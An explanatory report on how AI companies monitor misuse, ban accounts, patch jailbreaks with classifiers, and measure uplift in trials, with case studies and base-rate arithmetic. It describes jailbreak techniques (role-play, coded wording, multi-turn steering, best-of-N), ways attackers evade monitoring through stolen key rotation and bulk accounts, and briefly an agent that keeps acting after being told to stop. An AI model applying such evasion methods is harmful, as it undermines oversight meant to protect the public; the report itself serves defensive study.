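# How AI companies detect misuse, ban accounts and patch jailbreaks, and how uplift trials can account for it

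## What a company can change after releasing a model, and what an uplift trial measures

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their most capable AI models on computers they own or rent, and customers reach those models through an app or a programming interface. Most customers want help with things like code, essays or spreadsheets, but a few want help with a cyberattack, a fraud or a weapon. The companies try to stop them with safeguards, which are any measures that stop or slow misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. Researchers usually test the model's abilities and its safeguards around the time of release. The company can still ban attackers and repair filters after the test ends, so the results may not reflect the risk over the following months.

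The defender is the company that runs a deployed model and can change its safeguards after release. An attacker is a user who tries to get the model's help for a harmful purpose. The contest between them continues after release because the defender does not expect its safeguards to stop every attacker. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it suspects that no company can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak, meaning every way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic therefore tried to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow in what they unlock or hard to find, and it relies on monitoring to catch and shut down the attacks that still succeed.

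### The defender's cycle

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's team detects and responds to misuse. The team first detects suspicious activity through automated tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then examine the activity to learn what the user was doing, how they did it and, where the evidence allows, who they are. The company bans the accounts involved and uses the findings to patch its classifiers (the filters described below) and revise its policies and products. Where relevant, it shares what it learned with governments, other threat investigators and the public.

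For the public part of that last step, companies often publish a disruption report, an account of misuse they found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including influence operations, fraud and biological misuse.

In practice several of these steps run at once, and software takes some of them without waiting for an investigator. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical company in enough detail to show how the parts might fit. A user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests first has the account suspended for a time. If the requests continue, the company warns the user and then bans the account, and in the worst cases a person reviews the record and reports the user to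 the authorities. Identity checks make it harder to open a new account. The company also pays people who report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains its model and its classifiers on the jailbreaks that have turned up. (The 24 hours is a stipulation. No real company need meet it.)

Defenders want to shorten exposure time, which runs from the first use of a jailbreak to a working patch, and lengthen evasion time, which is the time an attacker spends getting past safeguards, including time lost to bans. If an attacker can get around a ban in ten minutes with a new email address, the ban adds almost nothing to evasion time. If the attacker needs a week to find another identity, the ban may make some people give up.

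### Jailbreaks, classifiers and patches

*Explained*, a newspaper guide by Kumari from November 2026, describes several kinds of jailbreak. A user may ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or hide a request in coded language, odd spellings or a translation. A user may also start with harmless questions and steer the conversation towards the forbidden one over several turns.

How much a jailbreak unlocks matters more to the defender than how it works. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get the model to give blocked but probably harmless answers, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock some specific dangerous behaviour. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any request in a forbidden area. Someone planning a serious attack needs answers to many questions over days or weeks, and with a narrow jailbreak may have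 to find a new trick whenever the task changes. A universal jailbreak only has to be found once, by the attacker or somebody else, and the attacker can then use the model as though it had no safeguards.

Companies defend against jailbreaks by training the model to refuse and by using classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block or flag the dangerous ones. An input classifier reads the request, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it. The exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reads the two together, because it can be hard to tell what a list of quantities and temperatures is for without seeing the request. When a classifier triggers, the user may get a refusal or, as with Fable 5, an answer from a less capable model.

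Companies also choose how cautious to make a classifier. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. With this margin, a jailbreak that only just gets past the classifier can get answers to harmless requests but not to dangerous ones. The drawback is that legitimate users have some ordinary questions blocked.

A patch is a change to a classifier or a model that blocks a known jailbreak. The classifier is separate from the main model, so a company can retrain it without changing the model. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. Anthropic had suspended the model under a US export-control order, and the new classifier was in place when service resumed on July 1, with nothing for users to install. In a later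 post on these safeguards, Anthropic warned that it may change the classifiers again as it learns from real use.

### Why released weights are different

All of this depends on users reaching the model through the company. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe what the developer gives up by doing so. A company that hosts its model can roll out a fix to every user, watch for patterns of abuse and revoke accounts. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take them back, sees none of the users' requests and has no accounts to ban. It can publish a safer version, but that helps only those who adopt it, and an attacker has every reason to keep the old one.

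The safeguards inside the model are also weaker once an attacker has a copy of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious users can remove the parts of the code that prevent harmful uses, or undo the safety training by training the model further. This takes some skill, but as Tse and colleagues point out, one capable group can publish the modified model for people who could not have made it themselves.

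So a developer that plans to release weights has to do most of its defensive work beforehand, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. It can also delay releasing the weights. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its GLM-5.3 model first to vetted security partners, then more widely through a hosted service, and finally as downloadable weights. While a company hosts the model, it can still monitor use, ban accounts and patch jailbreaks, but it can't do any of this for copies that people later download and run themselves.

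The distinction between hosted and open-weight models is not always sharp. Some hosted services let customers train a model further on their own data, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override safeguards even though the weights never leave the company. Released weights can also help attackers against a hosted model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility that attackers will search an open-weight model for flaws that a similar closed model shares. They could search in private, where defenders could not observe them or slow them down with bans.

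### Uplift and the two-arm trial

Blocking a request reduces harm only if the answer would have helped. Uplift measures that help by comparing what an attacker achieves with the AI system to what they could already achieve without it. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes uplift as information or advice that helps someone cause serious harm and that they could not have got elsewhere, for example from a search engine.

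An uplift trial measures this by experiment. In the simplest version, researchers randomly assign volunteers to one of two groups, or arms. One arm can use the AI system and ordinary resources such as the internet, while the other can use only the ordinary resources. Everyone attempts the same task, usually a safe stand-in for a dangerous one, and the researchers count successes on a single outcome chosen in advance. Because assignment is random, the two arms should be alike on average in skill and motivation, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is due to the AI.

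Suppose 12 of 100 people succeed with the AI system, and 8 of another 100 succeed without it. The uplift is 12% minus 8%, or 4 percentage points. With groups of this size, luck could easily account for the difference, because a standard 95% interval around the estimate runs from about −4 to +12 points.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to state uplift as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. In this trial the ratio is 1.5. Ratios make it easier to compare tasks scored in different units, and the ratio becomes infinite when nobody succeeds unaided, which they treat as a sign that the system has given people an ability they lacked. But the ratio would also be 1.5 if 12 in 1,000 people succeeded with AI and 8 in 1,000 without it, a difference of only 0.4 percentage points. The difference is more convenient for estimating harm.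 If 50 people a year made an attempt, and the trial's figures held for them, a difference of 4 points would mean two additional successes a year. Clymer and colleagues also define uplift by subtraction, as the expected harm with the safeguarded AI system available minus the expected harm without it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a large trial of this kind. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, where they worked on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three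 core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. The people assessing the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

What a trial like this measures depends on its comparison arm. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of in the internet-only arm, so they measured what AI adds to internet access alone. A company deciding whether to release a new model faces a different question, because an attacker it turns away may be able to download a weaker model elsewhere. Researchers could measure what the new model adds beyond the weaker one by giving the weaker one to the comparison arm.

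### How volunteers differ from attackers

Random assignment makes the two arms of a trial similar, but it doesn't make the participants resemble attackers. Hong and colleagues recruited around Boston, through universities, social media and community events, and paid participants by the hour with a bonus for finishing. Attackers select themselves. They have a motive and sometimes relevant skill, and there may be very few of them, so the average effect on paid volunteers can be a poor guide to the effect on attackers. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly distinguish the average improvement for typical users from the worst case for determined ones.

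Attackers can also work for longer than trial participants. Clymer and colleagues count an effort as a misuse attempt only if a person spends more than two weeks on it, and they expect some attempts to take months. The Boston trial lasted eight weeks, which is long for a trial, but participants worked only four hours a day and were not allowed to study the subject in their own time.

After release, far more people look for jailbreaks than during a trial, many of them out of curiosity, and an attacker can also use what they share. To simulate a novice working alone, Hong and colleagues barred participants from messaging, posting and asking for outside help. This also keeps one participant's discovery from spreading to the others, but it removes a channel that real attackers use.

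Attackers who expect a ban may also disguise the purpose of a request or spread the work over several accounts, which takes time. Volunteers who work openly on accounts that the researchers supply have little reason to do this and would lose little if they were banned. In the Boston trial, the models ran without safety classifiers, so the participants did not have to get past those either. Motive, patience and shared methods raise an attacker's chance of success, while the work of hiding lowers it.

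### Frozen tests and responsive defenders

A frozen test uses one fixed model version with fixed safeguards, usually over a short time. Its advantages are that every participant in the AI arm faces the same obstacles and that another team can repeat the test and compare results. If the trial with 12 and 8 successes was frozen, its 4 points are the uplift from that model version behind those safeguards. The uplift may be higher or lower in a service where the company and the people misusing the model both keep adapting.

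Alternatively, the trial can include a responsive defender, who monitors use, bans accounts and patches jailbreaks while the test is running. A participant who sets off too many alarms might lose an account in the second week, and a jailbreak that worked on Monday might fail by Thursday. Such a trial measures the uplift from the whole service, including the people who watch it and how quickly they act. To make the result interpretable, the researchers need a response policy, written in advance, that sets out which events trigger which defensive actions and how soon. Otherwise the result would depend on whatever the staff happened to do that month. For example, the policy might require suspending an account within an hour of a second confirmed request for help with malware.

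A test can change while it runs without including a responsive defender, meaning one who acts on what the participants do. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, because those models had just come out, not because of anything the participants had done. With a responsive defender, one person's jailbreak can change what everyone else in the AI arm can get from the model the next day.

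## Monitoring usage to find misuse

An AI company has to find misuse before it can ban the account or patch the jailbreak. Some misuse is obvious from a single request, such as a plain question about how to make a nerve agent. But an attacker can split a project into requests that each seem ordinary, so companies look for patterns across whole conversations, an account's history and many accounts at once.

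### Four levels of monitoring

The narrowest level is a single exchange: one request and its answer. Checking exchanges one at a time works well when the content is dangerous whoever asks for it, and the company then needs no record of the user's earlier activity. It works badly when an innocent person might make the same request as a malicious one. For example, a network administrator and a thief may both want the same script for finding unpatched servers.

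The added context of a whole conversation can expose a jailbreak that a user builds up over several turns. It can also expose problems with an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop.

A skilled attacker may spread a project across many conversations. In its September 2026 account of disrupted operations, Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that had a lead agent divide its reconnaissance among many other agents working in parallel. The group also saved target lists and stolen passwords between sessions, so a new conversation could continue the work of an earlier one. Someone who read just one of these conversations might have seen only a routine network scan.

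Examining an account over days or weeks can bring such pieces together. It can also reveal best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Any one variation may look like a confused user's odd request, but hundreds in a row are conspicuous. An account's history also helps detect stolen credentials, because a thief's requests may differ from the owner's usual ones.

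Attackers can hide from this monitoring too. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media using stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's account. The hacker's software switched between keys so that its requests mixed with those of the rightful owners. Anthropic says the campaign ran on stolen keys for a month. Most of the activity on each of those accounts may have been innocent.

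The widest level of monitoring compares many accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Cambodia, whose users wrote romantic messages to strangers, made images of forged passports and promoted fake investments. Some users in the network translated staff announcements or kept records of employees' debts. Comparing the accounts makes it easier to recognize that one used to translate staff announcements may belong to a scam compound rather than an ordinary office.

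To compare accounts, a company needs some way to link them, such as shared payment details or near-identical prompts. These links can be misleading, because thousands of students may share a university's internet address. This kind of analysis also can't detect an attacker who uses a single account unconnected to any other.

### Blocking in real time and reviewing later

A real-time classifier has to be fast because the user is waiting, and cheap because the company runs it on every request it covers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the classifiers the company deployed were smaller than those it had tested against large numbers of human attackers, and might be less robust as a result.

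Offline monitoring examines exchanges after the user has received the answer. Because no user is waiting for the result, the company can use a larger model, read the whole conversation and compare it with the account's earlier activity. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company's offline monitors perform better than its real-time classifiers for this reason, but cannot intervene immediately. The monitors also let Anthropic measure how often dangerous exchanges get past the real-time classifiers and how often those classifiers block innocent ones.

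Finding a jailbreak late is more useful when the attack takes a long time. Anthropic expects someone developing a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If the company finds the jailbreak on the second day, the attacker won't get most of those answers. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker where a small amount of help is enough.

Cyberattacks can move much faster. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data theft and extortion group, went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours. In another break-in, attackers used one stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An overnight review would find such an attack after the data had been stolen, so defenders need real-time blocking, or at least very frequent offline checks, for this kind of misuse.

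Anthropic used automated safeguards and staff investigations to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. To test its offline monitors, it planned to run them on the traffic of people it pays to find jailbreaks. The company knows these people are trying to get past the classifiers, so it can count how many of their successful attempts the monitors catch. But they have permission to attack and little reason to disguise what they are doing, so the monitors may work better against them than against real attackers.

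### Stored data and the privacy objection

An AI company can review an account's last few weeks of conversations only if they were stored. Many business customers used to have zero data retention, meaning the company discarded prompts and answers once it had processed them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company required 30 days' retention for Fable 5 and models of similar ability from June 9, 2026. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

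Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, and that software cannot connect them if it checks each interaction and then discards it. This is a good argument for storing data, but it doesn't show how long to store it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular. If an attack takes three months, the company may have deleted the early questions by the time the later ones reveal their purpose. Anthropic keeps flagged material for longer, but that helps only if the early questions looked suspicious at the time.

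Customers objected, particularly in regulated industries. Banks, law firms and drug companies have rules about who may see certain documents, and giving another company custody of their data meant notifying their own clients and rewriting contracts. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. Anthropic had warned that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz).

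Anthropic first responded by limiting who could read the stored conversations. By default, no employee could read them. If the automated systems flagged a conversation, a small set of approved reviewers could open it, and Anthropic recorded each access in a log that the reviewers could not alter. Anthropic also said that it did not train models on the data. But many customers objected to an outside company holding the data and to its employees reading it, rather than to monitoring itself.

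Both companies then introduced systems that give customers control of the stored data. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system in which the customer either stores the content itself or holds the only keys to an encrypted copy at OpenAI. Software looks for patterns across interactions, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic released an early version of a similar system in November. Metz writes that customers still keep 30 days of prompts and answers, but in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software makes "occasional 15-minute scans". The customer receives an alert with the details, while Anthropic receives an alert but can't access the data.

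This works well for a stolen key, because the owner wants to know about the theft and can recognise requests that its staff did not make. It works less well if the attacker is the customer or the person who reads the alerts. The AI company can still act on the alert, but it can't check whether it is a false alarm unless the customer agrees to share the conversation. An attacker who moves between two customers' stolen keys may also be harder to follow when each customer holds its own records.

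In September, before the new system was ready, Anthropic began letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. For those customers, it gave up the stored history that it had called necessary in June. That may have been a reasonable risk with large, well-known firms, but anyone who stole one of their keys would have been harder to spot until the new system was ready.

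### Few attackers among millions of accounts

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to attackers. If its detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users. A company that banned every flagged account would ban about 111 innocent users for each attacker.

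In general, if a fraction p of accounts is malicious, and the detector catches a fraction d of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the malicious share of the flagged accounts is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When attackers are this rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flagged accounts that belong to attackers far more than catching the last few attackers does. Catching all 100 attackers would raise that share only from 0.9% to 1.0%, but halving the false alarms would nearly double it. The share also rises when misuse is more common. If 10,000 of the accounts belonged to fraudsters, about 47% of the accounts the same detector flagged would be theirs. So a method that works well against fraud may be nearly useless on its own against people trying to build biological weapons.

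A second review can remove most of the false flags. Suppose a larger model or a person examines each flagged account, and keeps the flag on 95% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones. About 86 attackers and 100 innocent users remain, which raises the malicious share to about 46%. That may be enough to justify a closer look at each account, but if the company banned them all, more than half of the bans would fall on innocent users. The two stages together also miss about 14 of the 100 attackers.

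The 1% is easy to get wrong because it has to describe the reviewer's performance on innocent users whom the detector has already flagged, who are the difficult cases. A virologist whose questions set off the detector may worry the reviewer for the same reasons, so a reviewer who wrongly suspects 1% of randomly chosen users could wrongly suspect a much larger share of such virologists.

The company also has to choose a threshold, the level of suspicion at which the detector flags an account. The table compares three thresholds for the same service, with the same second review and 15 minutes of work per flagged account. The detection rates are invented.

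| Threshold | Attackers caught by detector | Innocent users flagged | Accounts to review | Hours of review | Attackers left after review | Malicious share after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.01% | 1,070 | 270 | 67 | 87% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 10,090 | 2,500 | 86 | 46% |
| Loose | 97% | 1% | 100,100 | 25,000 | 92 | 8% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one finds 19 more attackers but takes about 9,000 more reviews, or roughly 475 per extra attacker. Moving from the middle to the loose one finds about seven more but takes 90,000 more reviews, or about 13,500 per extra attacker. Few companies would do that many reviews to catch spammers, but companies might if each attacker could start an epidemic. The company also has to spend the review time again whenever it repeats the check, which is a strong reason to have a model do most of the second review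 and leave people only the hardest cases.

Anthropic did a large review of this kind in 2026, after finding a gap in its own monitoring. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August risk report, the biological-weapons classifiers did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on models. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so reviewers received no flags.

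Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent on these platforms, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to test it. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Most of the narrowing came from knowing who the users were and what work they were doing, which a company often doesn't know about its customers. The red-teaming transcripts are still a weak point, because staff read only a random 30 of the 378, and Anthropic concedes that an attacker could probably have got hired as a red-teamer. If one of the 378 had been malicious, the sample would have had about an 8% chance of including it. Anthropic could do the review only because it had kept the transcripts. If it had kept them for only 30 days, it would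 have lost most of the evidence before anyone noticed the problem.

### Leads from outside

AI companies also get leads from outsiders, who can see things the companies can't. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp, one of the services the scammers used to approach victims. Other leads come from researchers, such as the Amazon team that reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak in its most dangerous subject areas, and it hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen API keys. Police who seize a suspect's computer could also supply account names, though in the Cambodian case OpenAI describes passing information to the authorities, not receiving it.

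A good lead also avoids much of the base-rate problem. Suppose a tip points to 200 accounts, of which 20 are malicious. The detector from the earlier example would flag 18 of the malicious accounts and most likely none of the innocent ones. Nearly every flag would be right because one account in ten in this group is malicious, instead of one in 100,000.

Leads from outside the company are more likely to reveal misuse that leaves public traces. A scam, for example, has victims who may complain to WhatsApp or the police. Someone who spends two months learning to grow a pathogen may give outsiders nothing to report until it is too late, so the company depends much more on its own monitoring to detect this kind of misuse.

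### Signs that monitoring is failing

A company can measure how long the attackers it finds had gone unnoticed. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. With delays that long, monitoring does little to limit the harm from attacks that take hours or days. A short average delay offers only limited reassurance, because it leaves out attackers the company hasn't found.

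It is also a bad sign when a company learns of serious cases only from outsiders. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was running without classifiers to block biological misuse. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the access had already been open for several weeks.

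A company can also use outside reports to roughly estimate what share of attackers its monitoring catches. If outsiders report 20 attackers and the company had already flagged 12 of them, its monitoring catches perhaps 60% of attackers of that kind. This estimate will be too high if outsiders mostly notice careless attackers, whom the company would also find easily.

Some attackers spread their work over several companies' models. The hacker who attacked European political parties had agents check findings from different AI models, and another group took several providers' API keys from a single AI vendor. One company might see only a request to tidy up some code while another sees a question about an unfamiliar login page, so each company's monitoring could work as designed and still miss the attack. Companies can reduce the problem by sharing what they find, as OpenAI did with others in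 its industry after the Cambodian case. But an attacker can do the most incriminating part of the work with an open-weight model, where no company would see it.

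## Banning accounts and keeping banned users out

When a company finds misuse, it can warn the user, suspend or ban the account, look for other accounts the same person controls, and in the most serious cases tell the police. A ban stops the misuse on one account, and how much more it achieves depends on how hard it is for the person to get another.

### From a warning to a police referral

A company should require stronger evidence for steps that would do more harm to an innocent user. A mistaken warning does little damage, so a company can send one on fairly weak evidence. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the company warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules. For customers who use the programming interface, warnings depend on the level of violations across the whole account. This makes sense because a business may pass on requests from thousands of its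 own users, and one bad request reveals little about the business. But a warning also alerts a real attacker that the company has noticed something.

A suspension interrupts the misuse and gives the company time to check. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced suspensions for people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that the user loses access for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a police report. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* reports instead that OpenAI has set no standard length. The user gets an email with the reason and a link to appeal, but appealing does not restore access in the meantime. For the worst violations, such as uploading abuse images, OpenAI may close the account without these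 steps.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides whether to ban a user in cases of possible violence. Software flags a conversation, and trained reviewers read its context and look at the user's behaviour over time. If they find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

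To ban the other accounts, the company needs evidence that they belong to the same person or group. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one case in which someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In another, many Korean-speaking users were active in the same narrow time windows, and each account seemed to be used for a different task, such as setting up servers or adapting browser extensions. The email address is much stronger evidence than the timing, which colleagues in an ordinary office might share. Wrongly linking accounts can do more damage than wrongly banning a single account, because it can extend one ban to a whole group of innocent users.

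OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals. Without one, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI found a larger number of dangerous users than before or lowered its threshold for referring them.

OpenAI had already lowered its threshold for referring accounts to the police once, and the lower threshold would have changed its response in one case. On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company had banned the shooter's account in June 2025. Reviewers had considered telling the police but saw no credible and imminent planning.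 OpenAI would have referred the account under its revised criteria, which no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack.

The ban also failed to keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but according to CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban* (2026), the company found a second account only after police released the shooter's name. O'Leary doesn't say in the letter what the shooter used the second account for, so it is unclear whether a more effective ban would have changed anything. A referral to the police might have, because they can act on a threat after the person has stopped using ChatGPT.

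### Wrong bans and appeals

A wrongly banned user may lose a tool they need for work, along with their past conversations. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, but may restrict what they can export depending on the violation. It can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, which interrupts the work of members whose accounts are in good standing.

People who work on protecting others are among those most at risk of a wrong ban, because their questions resemble an attacker's. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* reports that OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" in October 2026. The researcher had been posting about taking control of a Samsung television to find out what data it collected, and denied using OpenAI's models to look for or exploit flaws. By October 28, OpenAI had not confirmed what triggered the ban.

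Appeals give a rough idea of how often bans are wrong. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably well below that, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. It is probably above 42,000, though, because some innocent people don't appeal and reviewers may reject some good appeals.

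The share of successful appeals has also risen. In the second half of 2025 Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. Its bans may have become less accurate as their number grew from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The ban totals are a poor measure of dangerous misuse, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as signing up from a country it doesn't serve. The 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026 are a tiny fraction of the total.

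### A ban as a cost

After a ban, an attacker who wants to continue needs a new account and may have to redo work left in the old one. Someone who planned everything in one long chat may lose a lot, but the Chinese-speaking espionage group described earlier saved its target lists and passwords between sessions and could probably have resumed quickly.

The attacker also risks being identified. OpenAI's policy, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is to give user data to authorities under valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. That is few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and such requests are less of a risk to an attacker who signed up with false details.

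The cost of new accounts is easier to put into numbers. Suppose an attacker needs 40 days of access to a model and has a 20% chance of a ban on each of those days. On average the attacker will get

40 × 0.20 = 8 bans.

If it takes 6 hours to get each new account, the bans add 48 hours to evasion time. If identity checks raise that to 30 hours per account, the bans add 240 hours. For someone who works eight hours a day, the project takes 46 working days in the first case and 70 in the second. Someone who has to finish within 40 working days would get about 35 days of access if each account takes 6 hours to get, but only about 23 if each takes 30.

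These are averages, and the number of bans would vary by chance. About nine in ten such attackers would get between 4 and 12. Some might also give up. If one in ten of those remaining gave up after each ban, 43% would still be trying after the eighth.

All of these figures assume 6 hours per account, which is probably far too high for a well-organised group. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* summarises a case in which, according to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. At 6 hours each, those accounts would have taken more than 32,000 hours to create, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person, so whoever set them up must have had a much faster method. The accounts averaged only about 56 requests each, so losing a few would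 hardly have mattered. This was an attempt to exploit the model commercially, not to get help with a weapon, but it shows how little a single ban can hinder someone who has accounts in bulk.

A company could estimate how long a ban keeps people off its service by banning paid testers and timing their return. It would need separate estimates for novices and organised groups, because an average across both might not be accurate for either.

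### Identity checks

Identity checks are meant to make it hard for banned users to open new accounts, with little inconvenience to honest users. Anthropic began introducing them in April 2026, for access to certain capabilities and as part of routine checks on its platform. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Most people finish within five minutes. To pass the check, a banned user may need another person's document and that person's face.

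The checks could limit how many times an attacker can return, which may matter more than the added hours. If the attacker in the example could use only three identities, the third ban would end the project, and fewer than 1% of such attackers would get their 40 days of access.

An identity check keeps out a banned person only if the company recognises them when they apply again. Anthropic says that it uses the documents solely to confirm who users are and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and does not say whether it compares new applicants with people it has banned. A check also can't keep out an attacker whom the company has never caught, since that person can pass under their own name. Checks don't always stop organised criminals either. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking group that collected verified accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces despite those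 sites' identity checks.

The main drawback of identity checks for honest users is the loss of privacy. An outside firm, Persona, holds the documents and selfies for Anthropic, which can look at them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Some users will not want to hand over a passport, and others have no document that the company accepts. It therefore makes sense to require checks first for the capabilities that could do the most harm, because keeping banned users out matters more there.

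### Banning at once or watching first

An immediate ban limits the harm from the account the company has found. It also warns the user's associates, who may abandon their accounts or change how they work before investigators find them. If the company delays the ban and watches the account, it may find the rest of the group, but the misuse continues in the meantime.

Suppose an investigator finds one account in a scam network of 20. If the company bans it at once and never finds the other 19, those accounts add up to 570 account-days of misuse over the next 30 days (19 accounts for 30 days). If the investigator instead watches for a week and finds 12 more, the company can ban 13 accounts together. The total then falls to 301 account-days (20 accounts for 7 days, then 7 accounts for 23 days). This assumes the scammers don't replace banned accounts. If they can do so within a day, waiting has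 almost no advantage.

In this example, waiting allows one more week of misuse on the known account. That may be worth accepting for a slow propaganda campaign with few readers. It would be far too dangerous if someone were using the account to break into a hospital, since an intruder can take control of a victim's systems in hours, or to get real help with a pathogen.

Stored conversations make the choice easier. If the company has kept the last 30 days of an account's activity, it can ban the user immediately and search those records for related accounts. It then loses only the chance to see what the user would have done next. It could also leave the account open but block its most dangerous requests. After finding the espionage group, Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity, so anyone who came back might lead investigators to others.

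### How banned users carry on

Some banned users return with new accounts. OpenAI disrupted a Russian influence operation called Stop News in October 2024, and in October 2025 it reported banning a new set of accounts working for the same operation. The operators were again writing for websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. They made far fewer images with ChatGPT than before and used it mostly for text, including scripts for videos they produced with other companies' tools. A TikTok channel linked to the operation was showing an AI-generated newsreader by January 2025, about three months after the first disruption.

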